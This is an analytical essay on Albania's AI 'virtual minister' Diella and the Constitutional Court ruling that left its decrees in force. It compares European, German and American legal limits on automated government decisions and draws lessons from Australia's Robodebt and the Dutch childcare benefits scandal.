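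The legal basis was much more modest than the promise. Two presidential decrees, of 12 and 15 September, made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* describes how Rama gave Diella the floor in parliament and explained that the decree had made Diella part of his own responsibilities. In October 2025 he announced that Diella would have 83 "children", one AI assistant for each of his party's members of parliament. These assistants would advise the members by taking notes and making suggestions.

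Diella does not appear to have awarded any contracts so far. The Constitutional Court describes it as a tool for processing procurement data faster, with the aim of preventing unlawful conduct. In a second lawsuit against the government over Diella, the actor Anila Bisha accuses state institutions of using her image and voice unlawfully, according to Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026).

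Prosecutors are investigating tenders at AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reports that they accuse the agency's former director and her deputy of breaking the rule of equal treatment in tenders and of belonging to a structured criminal group. They also accuse two businessmen of intimidating rival bidders into dropping their appeals. They have seized assets worth €40 million from five people. These are still accusations, and in October 2026 Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* described the former director as under investigation and required by a court to report regularly to the prosecutors.

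The accusations concern the agency's tenders, not Diella's actions, but they reveal a weakness in Rama's plan. Prosecutors suspect that officials wrote the criteria for some tenders to suit particular companies. An incorruptible system that scored the bids by those criteria would still pick the favoured company. It also could not have stopped anyone from threatening a competitor. To prevent this kind of corruption, Diella would also have to write or check the criteria, and someone would have to check the people who maintain Diella.

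### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the court to strike out the passages about Diella in both decrees. They argued that only parliament can create a body of ministerial rank, and the court sent the case to a plenary session, according to NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025). The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

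Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) reproduces the court's October statement in full. The court can hear only the kinds of case that Article 131 of the constitution lists, and it considered three of them:

- It can review whether general rules comply with the constitution. But the passages on Diella affected only one person, the prime minister, and did not by themselves create any new power or structure.
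- It can settle disputes over powers between state bodies. But a group of members of parliament can bring such a case only if it is a party to the dispute or the dispute directly harms it, and neither was true here.
- It can review whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office. But whatever the decrees called Diella, no actual office-holder existed whose eligibility the court could examine.

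The decrees therefore stay in force, but the court did not uphold the appointment. It wrote that there was no room to examine the merits of the opposition's claims, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026).

Under the court's reasoning, the title of minister has little legal meaning. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court calling the virtual minister an AI program that is not a natural person with legal capacity and cannot act independently. The program has no rights of its own, so the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to it. It is also not a ministry, because it has no organisational structure, no property of its own and no legal responsibility for its actions.

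This reasoning protects Diella only while it has no power. A decree that let Diella choose the winners of tenders would presumably create a new power, which the court could not find in these decrees, and the court could then review it. The government would probably lose, because the court also stated that a technological tool cannot "create, extend, transfer or replace" public powers. But the court said this without ruling on the merits, so it is uncertain how strictly later courts will apply it.

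The court also set conditions for any use of AI by public bodies, which Radio Nacional (2026) reports in most detail. They need a clear and predictable legal framework for such use, especially where the results could affect people's rights or duties. They must ensure human and institutional oversight, cybersecurity, protection of personal data and safeguards against discrimination and algorithmic bias. They must also be able to suspend the system if someone might manipulate or compromise its data. Responsibility always stays with the body or official that holds the power by law, and nobody may avoid it by blaming the technology.

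These conditions would affect Rama's plan. A company that loses a tender has a legal interest at stake, so the government would need a clear legal basis before Diella scored any bids. The condition on suspension is too narrow, because a system can govern badly even with good data. The condition on responsibility could also be weak if officials sign whatever ranking Diella produces, as the Dutch student-grants officials did with their computer's proposals. Only the condition on human oversight addresses that problem, and the reported conditions do not specify how much checking is enough.

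Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have examined the merits and struck out the passages. In their view, a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions, so an AI system cannot be one. They also rejected the defence that the title was merely a political choice or a matter of image, saying the title conflicts with the laws on how the government and state administration are organised.

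The majority could reply that the prime minister bears the responsibility. That answer works while Diella is only a tool. It would be much weaker if Diella decided thousands of tenders a year, because Rama could not examine them all and parliament could remove him only for the overall result. The dissenters' rule would address that case by requiring a human minister, but Diella could still decide the tenders in practice if that minister never read the files.

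A third judge agreed with the result but thought the court had decided more than it needed to. He considered it enough that the passages affected one person and were not general rules. He objected that the applicants had not raised the other two grounds, and warned that ruling on them anyway might make it harder for someone to bring those questions to the court later.

### Automated decisions in European law

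Albania wants to join the European Union, where several laws limit automated decisions about individuals. The best known, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, decisions based on the person's explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Governments mainly use the last exception. For example, a state that wants to automate its tax assessments can pass a law authorising it.

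A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice makes it harder for an agency to get around the word "solely" by having an official sign every decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A woman whose loan application had failed wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

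That test depends on what officials do with a system's output, not on who signs the form. If a benefits office followed an AI system's recommendation in 98 of 100 cases, the recommendation could count as the decision, and the office would need a law authorising it. The judgment gives no figure, so the result is less clear if the office followed the recommendation in 70 of 100 cases. The test would also do little for most companies that lose a tender to Diella's ranking, since the GDPR protects natural persons.

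The Court of Justice has also strengthened the right to an explanation, which matters for the moral argument that people must be able to follow the reasons for binding decisions. In February 2025 it ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex mathematical formula would not be enough.

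The EU's AI Act instead regulates the system before anyone uses it. Article 14 requires designers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. This standard is more realistic than requiring a signature, but an overseer can meet every part of it and still approve almost everything, particularly if she has two minutes for each file.

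These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. Until December 2027, public bodies can introduce systems for deciding on benefits without meeting the Act's oversight duty, although the GDPR still applies.

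The Act's list of high-risk uses also omits awarding public contracts and setting tax rates, although it includes deciding who may receive public benefits, helping judges interpret the law, and serving as a safety component in road traffic management. A traffic-light controller could therefore face stricter duties than a system that chose a country's income-tax schedule. The legislators probably never considered a system of the latter kind, because no member state had proposed one.

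German law draws the clearest line between rules and discretion. Since 2017, § 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG) has allowed an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion about what to do nor a margin of judgment in applying a vague term. Under § 24, the authority must consider important facts that a person submits and that the automatic procedure would not pick up.

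If a law sets a parking fee of €120 a year for every resident, a computer may issue the bill. But if the law lets the city waive the fee "in cases of hardship", the computer may not refuse a waiver on its own, however well it predicts what an official would decide. A good system might treat similar applicants more consistently than twenty officials with different ideas of hardship, but the restriction keeps every automatic decision easy to check against the rule.

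The German provision covers only individual cases. General regulations fall under Article 80 of the German constitution. Under that article, a statute may authorize only the federal government, a federal minister or the state governments to issue regulations, and it must specify the content, purpose and scope of that power. An AI system could draft a regulation, but one of those authorities would have to issue it.

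### Delegation in American law

American constitutional law places fewer explicit limits on who or what may make a decision. Its main test is whether Congress has provided an intelligible principle when delegating rule-making. The Supreme Court has applied this test leniently and last struck down a statute for failing it in 1935. In 1943, for example, the court accepted an instruction to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

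Coglianese and Lehr argued in 2017 that agencies could meet this test when they used machine learning. An algorithm needs a precisely defined objective to run, so the principle it follows is more explicit than most in American statutes. Courts have been stricter about delegating power to private parties, mainly because a company may use that power against its competitors. Coglianese and Lehr consider that concern much weaker for an algorithm, which has no business interests of its own. Their argument is reasonable for the algorithm itself, but it doesn't cover the algorithm's supplier, which may have many business interests.

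By the same reasoning, "maximise the power mean of citizens' satisfaction at q = 0" is a far clearer instruction than "the public interest". But a formula serves the purpose of the test only if Congress, not the agency or a supplier, has chosen the exponent q.

A Supreme Court decision of June 2025, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, concerned an arrangement similar to an AI system setting a tax. American telephone companies pay a levy that subsidises services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Every quarter, a private non-profit company estimates how much money the programme will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set the rate. Critics argued that Congress had given its power to tax to the FCC, which had then passed it to a private company. The court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. It held that Congress did not have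 to set a maximum amount in dollars, and that the company only advised the FCC, which kept the final decision.

Under the FCC's rules, however, the estimate counts as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. An AI system could take the company's place and formally remain an adviser. In practice, its estimate would become the rate whenever the commissioners were busy or trusted it. The court accepted the arrangement because the FCC has the authority to revise the estimate. That condition is much easier to meet than the European test, which would depend on how strongly the FCC relies on the estimate.

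The constitution's rules on appointing officials may be a firmer obstacle. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a properly appointed superior must have the power to review patent judges' final decisions. An AI system cannot be such a superior, so a person would probably need the power to review its important decisions, though the judgment does not require that person to review every one.

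### Robodebt

These legal limits are loosest for fixed rules because such rules look harmless. The clearest evidence that they may cause harm is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019. The government wanted to recover welfare overpayments from people who had under-reported their earnings. Payments depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office mostly had yearly figures, so the scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

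Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she received benefits and correctly reported no income. The program would average her A$26,000 over the whole year, to A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, it would calculate that the state had overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she received them. She would get a demand for A$5,850, although she owed nothing.

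The arithmetic is right for someone with a steady income, but many people on benefits have irregular work. Officials had previously treated such mismatches as a reason to investigate. Under Robodebt, the agency instead asked recipients to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old. Before automation, the agency started about 20,000 of these reviews a year, compared with about 20,000 a week at the height of the scheme.

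When the Federal Court approved a settlement with the victims in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. The government had collected A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. In September 2025, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

The error was easy to find. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was probably unlawful. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled in individual cases that an average did not prove a debt. But the tribunal did not publish these decisions, and they set no binding precedent. The department did not appeal them, so no higher court ruled on the method, and the department kept using averages for everyone else. When one woman took her case to the Federal Court,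 the department recalculated her debt as zero, which ended her case. The government gave up the method only in November 2019, shortly before it conceded another woman's case. A royal commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes concluded in 2023 that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal".

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, a computer helped the tax authority choose which parents to investigate, but people made the decisions that ruined families. The authority paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and later checked whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that officials received no information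 about why an application had scored highly.

The score would have done much less damage under a milder rule. The tax authority read the law to mean that a parent who missed any condition was entitled to nothing. Suppose a family had childcare costs of €13,000 and received €12,000 from the state, but paid only €900 of the remaining €1,000. A proportional reduction would have cost the family about €92, but the all-or-nothing rule required it to repay the full €12,000. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and the authority often refused them a payment plan because it regarded them as fraudsters.

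By 2025 the Dutch state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Correction was slow partly because the highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, accepted the all-or-nothing reading for years, until October 2019. Parents also had little chance of proving that the authority had treated them unfairly, because it withheld documents from their files. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families, but most victims waited much longer for redress. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee found that parliament, the government and the courts had all failed the victims, and the government resigned the following month.

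Neither scandal involved an autonomous AI agent. A current language model could easily explain why a yearly average is an unreliable guide to a casual worker's income, so Robodebt is poor evidence that a capable system would make the same mistake. The Dutch case is more relevant to AI systems, because a learned model discriminated without officials having to choose discrimination in each case. It also shows that an advisory system can do serious harm when the people it advises cannot see its reasons.

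The time it took to correct these errors is more worrying for general government. For years, officials in both countries had evidence of the problem but also had reasons not to act on it, such as planned savings or public demand for toughness on fraud. A better algorithm would not have removed those reasons. The victims knew what they had earned or paid and could point to a law, but people under a governing agent would have no law to compare a bad tax schedule with.

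### AI in other governments

The United Arab Emirates has given an AI system a place in its cabinet. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced in June 2025 that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member from January 2026 and would also join the boards of federal bodies and state companies. Its announced task is to analyse decisions as the cabinet makes them and give technical advice. As described, it has no vote, and ministers can ignore its advice.

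Two months earlier, the same cabinet had approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that uses AI to track the effects of laws and suggest changes to them. The government expects this to make law-making up to 70 per cent faster. The suggested rules would apply to everyone, but people still decide whether to enact them. If they had 70 per cent less time, they would find it harder to read the suggestions carefully. Outsiders will also have difficulty judging how carefully the suggestions are read, since the country's partly elected federal council is mainly consultative and cannot remove the government.

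Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further, at least formally, in October 2025, when it announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board with a vote. The board runs state companies and does not make laws, so its decisions bind the public only indirectly. One vote changes the result only when the other members are almost evenly divided, so a system that always voted with the majority would have no effect on the outcome. But if other members began to follow SKAI's vote because they trusted its analysis, it could determine nearly every decision, and the minutes would not show that influence.
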